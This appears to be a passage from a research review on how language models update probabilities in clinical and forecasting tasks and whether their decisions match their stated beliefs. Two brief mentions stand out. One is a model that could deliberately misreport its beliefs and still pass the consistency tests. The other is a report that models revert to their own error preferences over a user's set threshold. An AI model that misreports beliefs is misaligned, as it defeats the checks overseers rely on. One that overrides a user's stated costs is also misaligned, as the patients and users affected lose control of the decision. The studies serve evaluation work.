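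These questions have no single correct answer, so experienced doctors take the test separately, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives an example in which 15 doctors on a panel choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An answer of −2 earns full credit, −1 earns 2/15 (about 0.13), 0 earns 1/15 (about 0.07), and the positive answers earn nothing. Because the doctors disagree, they don't all get full marks either, and the 18 in this example would average 85% on the question.

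In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

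The final version covered ten models, none of them current. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, but it outscored the reasoning models o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%).

Reasoning models chose the extreme answers too often. About 30% of the questions contained a finding that should not have affected the diagnosis, and the models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. One explanation is that a model may start from the prior that every detail in an exam question is relevant. That prior would be sensible for most exams but dangerous for a patient's file, where most details have no bearing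 on the diagnosis.

The score measures agreement with doctors, not with Bayes' rule. Doctors tend to overestimate the probability of disease after a positive test, so a panel could give full credit to an answer that is too strong. Fournier and colleagues' suggested wording for the scale is also ambiguous, because +1 means "more likely" and +2 means "very likely". For example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 1% to 8.3%. The update is large but the disease is still unlikely, so a careful reasoner could hesitate between +1 and +2.

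The errors on irrelevant findings are more convincing than the overall score, because a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the probability unchanged. However, the findings were classed as irrelevant based on the panel's opinion, and Fournier and colleagues note that recognising an irrelevant finding takes experience.

### Showing a model its earlier estimate

A hospital that uses a language model to monitor patients will ask it about the same person many times, and its earlier answers may be included in later prompts. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied how these earlier answers affect later ones, using records of 2,000 intensive-care stays from a public database.

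In half of the stays, the patient went on a mechanical ventilator between 12 and 72 hours after admission. Zeng and Zhang matched each of these to a stay without ventilation, with a patient of the same sex and similar age in the same type of unit. They took 6,580 snapshots of the patients' conditions, at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, stopping before ventilation began. At each snapshot, they had a model estimate the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

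The main model was Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, with visible reasoning turned off. It answered each question with two different prompts. One contained only the patient's data. The other also included the model's previous assessment, with its probability and the evidence it had listed for and against deterioration, and required the model to keep or revise that assessment.

Seeing the earlier assessment increased the model's error in 46% of the 4,580 snapshots after the first one in each stay, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The results were similar in a second set of 2,000 stays, where the model predicted whether a patient would need drugs to raise blood pressure, with the error increasing in 47% of cases and falling in 29%.

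These figures seem to describe a model that holds on to outdated beliefs, but a simpler fault could produce them. The estimates were 9.5 points higher, on average, when the model saw its earlier assessment. Raising an estimate always increases the error for a patient who doesn't need a ventilator in the next 24 hours and reduces it for one who does. If the rise is the same in both groups, and s is the share of snapshots where the patient does need one, then

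change in average error = 9.5 × (1 − 2s)

This equals the reported 3.6 points if s is 31%. That is plausible because half of the snapshots came from patients who eventually went on a ventilator, some more than 24 hours later. The same calculation for the blood pressure drugs gives 33%. So the extra error may come mostly from a general increase in the model's estimates, not from its failure to revise particular ones.

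Either explanation would be a fault, because the earlier assessment gave the model almost no new information. Each snapshot summarised the previous 24 hours, and all the snapshots came from the patient's first day in intensive care, so the current data already covered most of the measurements behind that assessment. Adding the assessment to the prompt should not have raised the model's estimates by nearly ten points. Repeating the warning signs may have caused the model to count them twice.

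The model also predicted the outcome very poorly. Its AUROC was 0.545 without the earlier assessment and 0.541 with it, barely better than guessing. Its Brier scores, 0.281 and 0.284, were worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% for everyone would have scored. Matching the patients made prediction harder because age, sex and type of unit no longer helped. But when a model's estimates contain so little information about the outcome, changes in their accuracy are weak evidence of how a competent model would update.

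Zeng and Zhang repeated the comparison with seven more open models, for a total of eight with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families; Google trained MedGemma for medicine. Every model's average error rose, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, when it was given the earlier assessment. Depending on the model, 53% to 60% of the estimates whose accuracy changed became worse. Qwen3 8B did worst on both measures, and the remaining experiments used only that model.

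Larger models were not consistently better. The harmful effect was weaker in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones but slightly stronger in the larger MedGemma. None of the eight was a frontier model. Given how much written reasoning improved updates in Filbry and colleagues' experiments, these results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Worsening and improving patients

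Zeng and Zhang tested how Qwen3 8B responded to new evidence by keeping its earlier assessment fixed and inventing the next set of measurements. These showed the patient's breathing getting worse or better by the same amount, within physiological limits. The table gives the size of each change and its average effect on the model's estimate, in percentage points.

| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply (litres per minute) | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement |
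|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The model's estimate moved in the right direction in at least 97% of cases when patients got worse and at least 87% when they improved. Stronger evidence nearly always produced larger changes. When the new measurements repeated the old ones, the estimate changed by only 0.7 points on average.

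Zeng and Zhang emphasise that bad news had a larger effect than matching good news. Measured in percentage points, this difference could be correct. If a Bayesian starts at 32%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 raises the estimate by 45 points. Equally strong evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/7, lowers it by only 26 points, because there is less room below 32% than above it. These numbers nearly match those in the last row of the table.

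The researchers tried to correct for this by dividing each change by the room available in that direction. Strong worsening evidence still had the larger effect, by 0.158 on average. But even with this correction, a perfect Bayesian would still show a difference unless the prior was 50%. In the example, the rise uses 66% of the available room and the fall uses 80%, so a perfect Bayesian would appear to favour good news, while at priors above 50% it would appear to favour bad news.

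The best evidence of a real imbalance therefore comes from the patients with the lowest prior estimates. Their corrected difference was 0.324 in favour of bad news, whereas a Bayesian with a low prior should show a difference in favour of good news. In the three groups with higher priors, the difference was only 0.036 to 0.067, which might be consistent with Bayes' rule.

Even this depends on whether the good and bad news were equally strong evidence. A patient's oxygen saturation of 96% can rise by only four points but can fall much further, and a fall to 89% is much more alarming than a rise to 100% is reassuring. Researchers could measure the likelihood ratios of such changes in the patient records, then compare them with the changes in the model's probability estimates on the log-odds scale.

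### Changing the supplied prior

In another experiment, the researchers kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier probability shown to the model, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They left the rest of the earlier assessment blank. Changing the earlier probability from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26 percentage points. For the blood pressure drugs, the effect was 24 points.

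Whether 26 points is too much or too little depends on what the supplied figure means. If it is the prior, and the current data are new evidence, Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds in every version. The log-odds are −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the final estimates should differ by 4.4 in log-odds. If the figure only summarises data already given to the model, the final estimates should be identical.

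The prompt supported the first reading because it instructed the model to maintain or revise its earlier assessment in light of new evidence. The data supported the second, because the current summary covered most of what a real earlier assessment would have used. A response between the two could also be reasonable, since a doctor who sees an unexplained estimate of 90% in a patient's notes might give it some weight in case whoever wrote it knew something else.

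An average in percentage points also doesn't determine how far the model's estimates moved on the log-odds scale. A rise from 37% to 63% is 1.1 units, a quarter of the shift required under the first reading, while a rise from 73% to 99.5% is about the same number of points but 4.3 units, nearly the full amount. Zeng and Zhang did not report the shift in log-odds.

They also report that the average error was 0.588 when the supplied figure pointed away from the patient's outcome and 0.326 when it pointed towards it. The difference of 0.262 is the same 26-point change in the estimates measured again, because changing the figure from 10% to 90% changes the error for any patient by exactly as much as it changes the estimate. It is not additional evidence of bad updating, since a misleading prior would make a perfect Bayesian less accurate too.

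In about 30% of snapshots, the model's estimate went down at least once as the supplied probability went up. This is an error under either reading, because a higher prior with the same evidence should give a higher posterior, and a redundant figure should have no effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model was unreliable, but it doesn't establish whether the model gave the earlier estimate too much weight or too little.

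A clearer test would include the source of the figure in the prompt. If the figure were described as the rate of ventilation among similar patients before any measurements, the correct shift would be 4.4 units. If it were described as another program's calculation from exactly the same measurements, the shift should be close to zero. A model that responded the same way to both would be failing to distinguish a prior from a conclusion drawn from measurements it already had. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines the separate question of whether a model's diagnostic decisions agree with the probabilities it states.

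### Accepting only corroborated revisions

Zeng and Zhang first tried to fix the problem with instructions. In one prompt, they told the model to assess the current data before looking at its earlier assessment, and in another they warned it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Both prompts slightly reduced the influence of the earlier estimate, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, but neither made the model more accurate. The warning increased the share of estimates that became worse by four percentage points.

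They then developed a filter called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), which needs no further training or calls to the model. It compares the model's estimate from the current data alone with its estimate after seeing the earlier assessment. It uses the second estimate only if changes in the patient's measurements support the difference, and otherwise uses the first.

The filter measures that support using up to seven respiratory measurements. It adds 1 for each measurement that has clearly worsened since the last snapshot and subtracts 1 for each that has clearly improved. Suppose the model estimates a risk of 40% from the current data alone and 55% when it is also given its earlier assessment. If the patient's oxygen saturation has dropped by three points and the oxygen supply has gone up by two litres per minute, the score is +2. A filter that requires a score of at least 2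 in the same direction as the change in the estimate would accept 55%. If only the saturation had changed, the score would be +1 and the filter would return 40%.

With this threshold of 2, the share of harmful changes fell from 60% to 47%. The filter accepted only 258 revisions, or 5.6% of the snapshots after the first. Choosing 258 revisions at random left the harmful share at about 60%, so accepting fewer revisions does not by itself explain the drop. A threshold of 3 reduced the harmful share to 42% but accepted only 1.7% of snapshots, and the difference in results between the two thresholds was not statistically significant.

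Of the 258 accepted revisions, 121 (47%) made the estimate worse and 137 made it better, a difference small enough to be chance. The average error was still very slightly higher than when the model never saw its earlier assessment. For this model and task, leaving the old estimate out of the prompt was at least as accurate and much simpler. The filter would be more useful if the earlier assessments contained information missing from the current data, such as a doctor's notes from a previous examination.

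## Whether decisions follow from the stated probabilities

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient doesn't need the exact probability of disease, only to know whether it is high enough. How high depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing the disease is nine times as costly as treating a healthy patient. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment has an expected cost of 9 × p, and treating has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Treatment is the cheaper option when p is above 10%. In general:

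threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

In the first section's example, the probability of disease after a positive test is 8.3%, so the doctor should not treat. If a model reports 12%, its error is less than four percentage points, but the decision changes because the treatment threshold lies between the two figures. Reporting 80% when the correct figure is 60% is a 20-point error, but it doesn't affect the decision because the doctor should treat at either probability.

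Whether an updating error leads to the wrong decision can depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Under-updating to 2.9% instead of 8.3% still leads to the right decision, not to treat, when the treatment threshold is 10%. If a missed case were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 5%, and the same error would leave a patient untreated who should be treated.

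A chatbot may give a probability in one answer and a recommendation in another, and nothing in the way it generates text forces the two to agree. The discussion so far has assumed that a model acts on the probability it states.

### Separating bad probabilities from bad choices

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed a way to measure the cost of a poor decision and find out how much of it comes from a wrong probability. They compare three choices: the one the model makes, the best one given the true probability, and the one its stated probability implies. If L is the expected cost of a choice under the true probability, then

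total regret = L(model's choice) − L(best choice)

belief loss = L(implied choice) − L(best choice)

optimization residual = L(model's choice) − L(implied choice)

The belief loss and the residual add up to the total regret. In the disease example, treating has an expected loss of 0.92 and not treating has an expected loss of 0.75, so wrongly choosing to treat increases the expected loss by 0.17.

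| Stated probability | Model's choice | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | Don't treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | Treat | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 8.3% | Treat | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 12% | Don't treat | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the model gives a probability that is too high but makes the right choice. It may have chosen correctly by chance, or it may have used a better estimate than the one it gave.

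The belief loss is also the regret that would remain if a program, instead of the model, made the choice using the model's stated probability and the costs.

Sun and colleagues used the benchmark described earlier, in which a model sees a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and must judge a new case. The true probabilities ranged from 2% to 98%. They asked each model, in separate chats, for a probability and for its decisions at nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. The next table shows each model's regret with five features, as a percentage of the largest possible regret.

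| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Medium | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

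GPT-5.5 with reasoning had zero regret with at most one feature, but its belief loss was 0.5 with three features and 1.7 with five. Without reasoning, both GPT models and Qwen lost more through their choices than through errors in their probabilities. A program that applied the costs to Qwen's stated probabilities would have cut its regret from 9.3 to 3.1, but the same program would have made Gemini's decisions worse.

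Oddly, reasoning seems to have made GPT-5.4 Mini's probabilities less accurate. The likely explanation is the assumption mentioned earlier, that it matters which features are present and not just how many. Under that assumption, a model could have only about five matching cases to learn from. When the correct answers were based on the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Mini's belief loss fell from 2.9 to 1.1 with reasoning but rose from 1.4 to 3.4 without it. The total regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell to about zero.

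To find out why models made choices that didn't fit their probabilities, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability and the costs, but not the table of cases. With reasoning, it always chose the action these implied. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7% of the time, about as often as when it worked from the table. Most of the mismatch without reasoning therefore seems to come from trouble comparing a probability with a pair of costs, though the researchers can't rule out that the model disregarded the probability they supplied.

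A model may also weigh possible errors differently from the user. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its stated beliefs and its decisions. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. For example, a model that gives a lot of weight to missing a disease might recommend treatment when the probability of disease is 5%, even after a user has set the threshold at 10%.

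### Training one part without the other

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning and compared four treatments:

- Belief-only training rewarded the model for stating a probability close to the true one.
- Decision-only training rewarded it for low total regret and ignored its probabilities.
- Mixed training used the first reward for half of the examples and the second for the other half.
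- Sequential training had the model state a probability and then choose an action in the same chat. It rewarded an accurate probability and a choice that fitted it.

The researchers trained and tested the model separately on tables of features, forecasts of severe hail around Denver, and AI-written clinical notes about simulated patients who might have pneumonia or a cold. They knew the true probabilities in all three tasks, and the model could reason briefly before answering. The table shows how each treatment changed regret in the hail task, in percentage points of the largest possible regret.

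| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate chats | Total regret, same chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 |
| Decision-only | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 |
| Mixed | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 |
| Sequential | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 |

After belief-only training, the model stated much better probabilities but hardly used them in its decisions unless they were already in the chat. After decision-only training, it made much better choices, but its stated probabilities barely improved and were still poor. Its choices also improved much less when it had to state a probability first in the same chat, partly because the untrained model already chose better in that format, which left less room for improvement.

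The split was similar on the clinical notes, where belief-only training cut belief loss by 7.9 points but total regret in separate chats by only 2.5. Decision-only training cut that regret by 18.0 points, but on the tables of features it reduced regret by just 1.5.

Some gains transferred to settings not used in training. When the researchers trained the model on tables of features with four of the nine thresholds, the treatments worked about as well on the other five. On the clinical notes, the benefits of decision-only and mixed training carried over to problems that added a third option of deferring the decision.

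Sun and colleagues describe results for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, as broadly consistent with these, but belief-only training made its hail probabilities more accurate and its hail decisions worse in both formats. Sequential training raised its regret on hail by 3.4 points even when the probability was in the same chat. Only mixed training clearly improved both models' hail probabilities and hail decisions in both formats.

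### What a decision reveals about a belief

Calculating regret requires known costs and true probabilities, which are rarely available for real patients. In February 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues proposed two tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that need only a model's stated probabilities, its decisions and the actual diagnoses.

The researchers applied the tests to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, none of which is current. Two of the four medical tasks used real records of patients who might have structural heart disease or diabetes. The other two used cases of fever and crying in children, generated from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. The researchers asked for a probability in one chat and a decision in another. For the decision, the model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

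One test is for conditional independence, meaning that once we know the stated probability, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, 30 of them have it, and the model diagnoses it in 40. If the diagnoses depend only on the stated 30%, about 12 of those 40 patients should be ill. If 24 are ill, the diagnoses contain information about the patients that the stated probabilities left out.

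Such a violation proves that the stated probability can't be the whole belief behind the decision. Yamin and colleagues show that this holds for any decision-maker who weighs expected costs, whatever the costs are and even if some choices are random. It doesn't hold if the costs vary from patient to patient. For example, a doctor who treats frail patients at a lower probability of illness than others would fail the test if frail patients were also ill more often than the stated probabilities implied. A noisy report could also cause a violation. If a model usually estimates 40% for a patient but states 30% once, its decision in another chat may reflect the 40%.

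All 16 combinations of model and task violated conditional independence, but many of the violations were small. Yamin and colleagues measured their size by predicting the diagnosis from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction varied widely between tasks. For DeepSeek R1, it was 22.4% on heart disease, but on crying infants adding the decision made predictions slightly worse.

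The other test, for monotonicity, checks whether a model's choices shift towards actions that make more sense for an ill patient as the stated probability rises. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five groups. Without specifying how good each action was, they looked for any set of relative values for the three actions that would make the choices shift steadily in that direction. If none exists, the decisions can't depend on the stated probability in any consistent way.

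Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed. The other six were consistent with choices that stayed level in places but never moved the wrong way.

Passing the decision tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A model that stated random numbers and chose random actions would satisfy conditional independence, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. A model can also pass without being a good Bayesian. When Yamin and colleagues tested the martingale property, using one more fact about the patient as the evidence, the models' errors were usually much larger than a conventional statistical model's. The models that did best on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

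### Betting and standing firm

Bets offer a more direct comparison, because the right bet follows from a belief and the odds. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 60%, the model should bet that the event will happen. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should stake (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 25%, of its money.

Pal and colleagues, whose diabetes experiment found incoherent updates, also gave the same seven older models open forecasting questions from Metaculus. They obtained each model's belief both from token probabilities and by asking for a number, then gave the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. At best, 79% of bets were on the side the model's belief favoured, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the other side more than half the time. When the goal was to maximise expected log wealth, most models' bets were further from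 the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the rules of betting were not the main obstacle. Each model also mostly kept betting on the same side when the researchers changed the goal from log wealth to plain winnings. The bets were therefore fairly consistent with one another, but not with the models' measured beliefs.

Two features of the experiment make the mismatch harder to interpret. A model that estimates an event's probability at 61% when the market's probability is 60% can bet on the "wrong" side because of a tiny variation in its estimate, and the 79% figure counts this the same as a large contradiction. The prompt also described the market as fair, which could be taken to mean that the market's probability was correct and neither side of the bet had an advantage. But treating the market as evidence should make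 bets smaller, and it doesn't explain a bet against a strongly held belief.

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its uncertain ones. The score for this consistency ranges from −1, when greater confidence always goes with changing answers more often, to +1, when it always goes with keeping them more often. The score does not depend on how often the model changes its answers overall.

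Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by token probabilities, but +0.64 when they sampled repeated answers. The model could therefore appear almost perfectly inconsistent or reasonably consistent, depending on which method a researcher used.

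Good calibration didn't guarantee that a model's bets matched its beliefs. When beliefs were measured by token probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to bet less in line with them, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two betting goals. When beliefs were measured by stated probabilities, the correlations were slightly positive. All of these correlations are weak evidence because they come from only seven models.

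Newer models do considerably better. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, they could give the model the threshold, tell it that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that wins nine points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came closest to the thresholds it was told to use. The poor betting that Pal and colleagues found may therefore be weak evidence about current systems.

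The gap between stated confidence and decisions may be harder to close when the decision is whether to answer at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the penalty for mistakes was high, and lost far more than if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence called for it.

### Beliefs inside the network

A model's activations may contain a better estimate than its words or actions show. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (May 2026), looked for such estimates in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using three games. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round, and the opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time. The other two are a version of poker and a word game in which one player bluffs.

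The researchers trained linear probes to predict hidden facts about each game from the activations just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five facts, including an opponent's card and the identity of the bluffer. The exception was the secret word in the bluffing game, for which the researchers had to read the activations with a cruder method.

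In the simple game, the best action given the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choices.

Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it can find information that the model never uses. As a check, they trained the same kind of predictor on the raw game history. This predictor was much worse than the probe at recovering several hidden facts, but almost as good at recovering the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. The payoff result depends on the probe's estimate of that strategy, so it is weak evidence of a sophisticated internal belief. However, the best response to the strategy the model stated in words also beat the model's own play, and that finding doesn't depend on a probe.

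Some of the models' poor choices came from a preference for the label "A" rather than from their beliefs. When A was the best action, models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was best. They still favored A after the researchers swapped the labels. Telling a model its decoded belief reduced this bias but didn't reliably increase its winnings. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

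Sobotka and colleagues also found cases where models chose good actions despite poor beliefs. In one version of the simple game, the model had to work out an opponent's type from its payoffs, and the probes could barely identify the type. Yet the larger models chose the best action more often than in easier versions, perhaps because they responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

### Measuring updates through decisions

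These results make the experiments in earlier sections harder to interpret, because most of those experiments measured updating by models' stated probabilities or token probabilities. If the correct answer is 8.3%, a model that states 12% may have updated badly, or it may have reported a good estimate badly and still make the right choice. A model may also state 8.3% correctly and then recommend treatment that this probability doesn't justify.

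A model's decision can be consistent with its stated probability even when both are wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for their confidence in an answer, then let them either give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would give its answer than of whether the answer was right.

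A model's decisions at different thresholds can reveal the probability it is acting on. If it would treat a patient at a threshold of 30% but not at 40%, it is acting as if the probability of disease is between the two. Sun and colleagues used their nine thresholds in this way. GPT-5.5 with reasoning always switched actions exactly once as the threshold rose. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in fewer than half of the cases with three or five features, so no single probability could explain its choices in the rest.

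Researchers could run such a series of decisions before and after a test result. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move the switching point from 20% to 69%. If the stated probability rose to 69% but the switching point stayed near 20%, the model's decisions would not reflect its stated update.

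## How updating errors appear in calibration and selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. For example, a model that has low confidence in a diagnosis can leave the case to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. An updating error does harm here mainly when it changes which cases the model is most confident about.

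Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, 532 yes-or-no factual questions with three different prompts. A scoring rule from Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, makes the results comparable. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a mistake costs t and an abstention earns nothing, so answering pays only when the answer is more likely than t to be correct. The average score per question is

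score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, t = 50% | Score, t = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 36.1% | 0.139 | −0.061 |
| May abstain if unclear | 42.7% | 25.6% | 0.104 | 0.019 |
| Checks itself, may abstain | 57.1% | 32.6% | 0.099 | −0.015 |

At a threshold of 50%, forcing the model to answer every question scores best. At 70%, only the cautious prompt scores better than never answering. The self-checking prompt is a poor compromise between these two approaches. Using the cautious prompt on a random three-quarters of the questions and forcing answers to the rest would give the same coverage as self-checking with a lower selective risk, 30.2%, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

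A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. To draw one, researchers sort the model's answers from most to least confident and plot selective risk as coverage grows. A good curve starts near zero and climbs to the model's overall error rate at full coverage. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. To get a better curve, the system has to give better answers or rank them better. Terven and colleagues improved the ranking by training a separate component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions, which the model gave without reasoning. Compared with a threshold on the model's own recalibrated confidence, this raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

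### Errors that a new threshold can repair

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it rates more likely, ill or healthy. A model that always reports the base rate is calibrated, as in the first section, but its risk-coverage curve is flat because it gives every patient the same confidence. If 1% of patients are ill, it classifies everyone as healthy with 99% confidence and misses every ill patient, yet its selective risk is only 1% at any coverage.

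Under-updating is easy to correct when the prior is 50%. Suppose half of a group of patients are ill and each takes the first section's 90%/90% test twice, with independent errors. The two results agree for 82% of patients, and Bayes' rule gives 98.8% confidence in the diagnosis for each of them. If a hospital requires 95% confidence, it gets answers for those 82%, with a selective risk of 1.2%. A model that moves its log-odds half as far as it should reports only 90% for the same patients, so it answers for nobody. Lowering the threshold to 85% restores the right set of answers. This works because the log-odds start at zero when the prior is 50%, so halving every update halves every final value and keeps their order.

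Over-updating has the opposite effect. A model that counts a single positive test twice reports 98.8% when the true figure is 90%. It passes the 95% threshold for every such patient and is wrong about 10% of them, twice the error rate the hospital thought it had allowed.

With other priors, changing the threshold is not enough. For example, two patients might each start with a 20% chance of disease. One has findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 36, and the other has no informative findings.

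| | Bayes' rule | Half-sized updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong findings | 90% ill | 60% ill |
| No informative findings | 80% healthy | 80% healthy |

The first patient's diagnosis is clearer, but the under-updater is less confident about it and would pass it to a doctor first. Changing the confidence threshold can't reverse that order. The disease probabilities, 60% and 20%, are still in the right order, so their AUROC doesn't change. A developer could therefore convert each disease probability into the observed frequency, turning 60% into 90%, before calculating confidence.

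This repair depends on the patients sharing a prior. If a third patient starts at 10% and also has findings with a ratio of 36, the correct probability is 80% but the under-updater reports 40%. A fourth patient who starts at 50% and has no informative findings stays at 50%, so the under-updater wrongly ranks the fourth patient as more likely to have the disease than the third.

Recalibration also can't correct the errors that arise when a model counts evidence twice in only some cases. Suppose the prior is 50% and one positive test raises the probability to 90%. The model reports 98.8% for a patient whose single positive test appears twice in the file, and also for a patient with two independent positive tests. Only the second number is correct, but a recalibration formula that uses only the reported probability must adjust both in the same way.

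### One test result, two base rates

Base-rate neglect causes this kind of confusion when a model is used for patients from different populations. Suppose 1,000 people come from a specialist clinic where half have the disease, and another 1,000 come from a screening programme where 1% have it. Everyone takes the test once, and it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Group | Result | People | Ill | Bayes' rule | Base-rate neglect |
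|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Positive | 500 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| Clinic | Negative | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Screening | Positive | 108 | 9 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Screening | Negative | 892 | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

The model that neglects base rates reports 90% for all 608 people with a positive result, of whom 459, or 75.5%, are ill. A developer who notices the gap could recalibrate the model to report 75.5%. The average would then be right, but the figure would be 14.5 points too low for the clinic's patients and 67 points too high for the people from screening. The average would also be wrong if the mix changed. For example, with 100 people from the clinic and 1,900 from screening, only 24% of those with a positive result would be ill.

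Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy would reveal no error, because it is 90% confident in every diagnosis and 1,800 of its 2,000 diagnoses are correct. Confidence also matches accuracy within each group, since the test is right 90% of the time in both. The error appears only when the results are also split by diagnosis. Of the 108 people from screening whom the model calls ill, 99 are healthy.

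Its risk-coverage curve does show the problem. Selective risk is 10% at any coverage because the model can't distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are more likely to be wrong. With Bayes' rule, the 892 most confident answers contain one error, the top 1,000 contain ten, and selective risk at full coverage is 5.5%. The AUROC for disease is 0.90 for the model and 0.96 for Bayes' rule. Base-rate neglect left AUROC unchanged in the first section's single population, so testing on data from one clinic could miss this drop in AUROC.

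### Diagnosing a case one finding at a time

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions. Five frontier models still chose an answer for 55% to 81% of 500 questions from one exam set and 53% to 82% of 490 from another. This could result from wrong probabilities or from choosing poorly when to answer, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that the two need not occur together.

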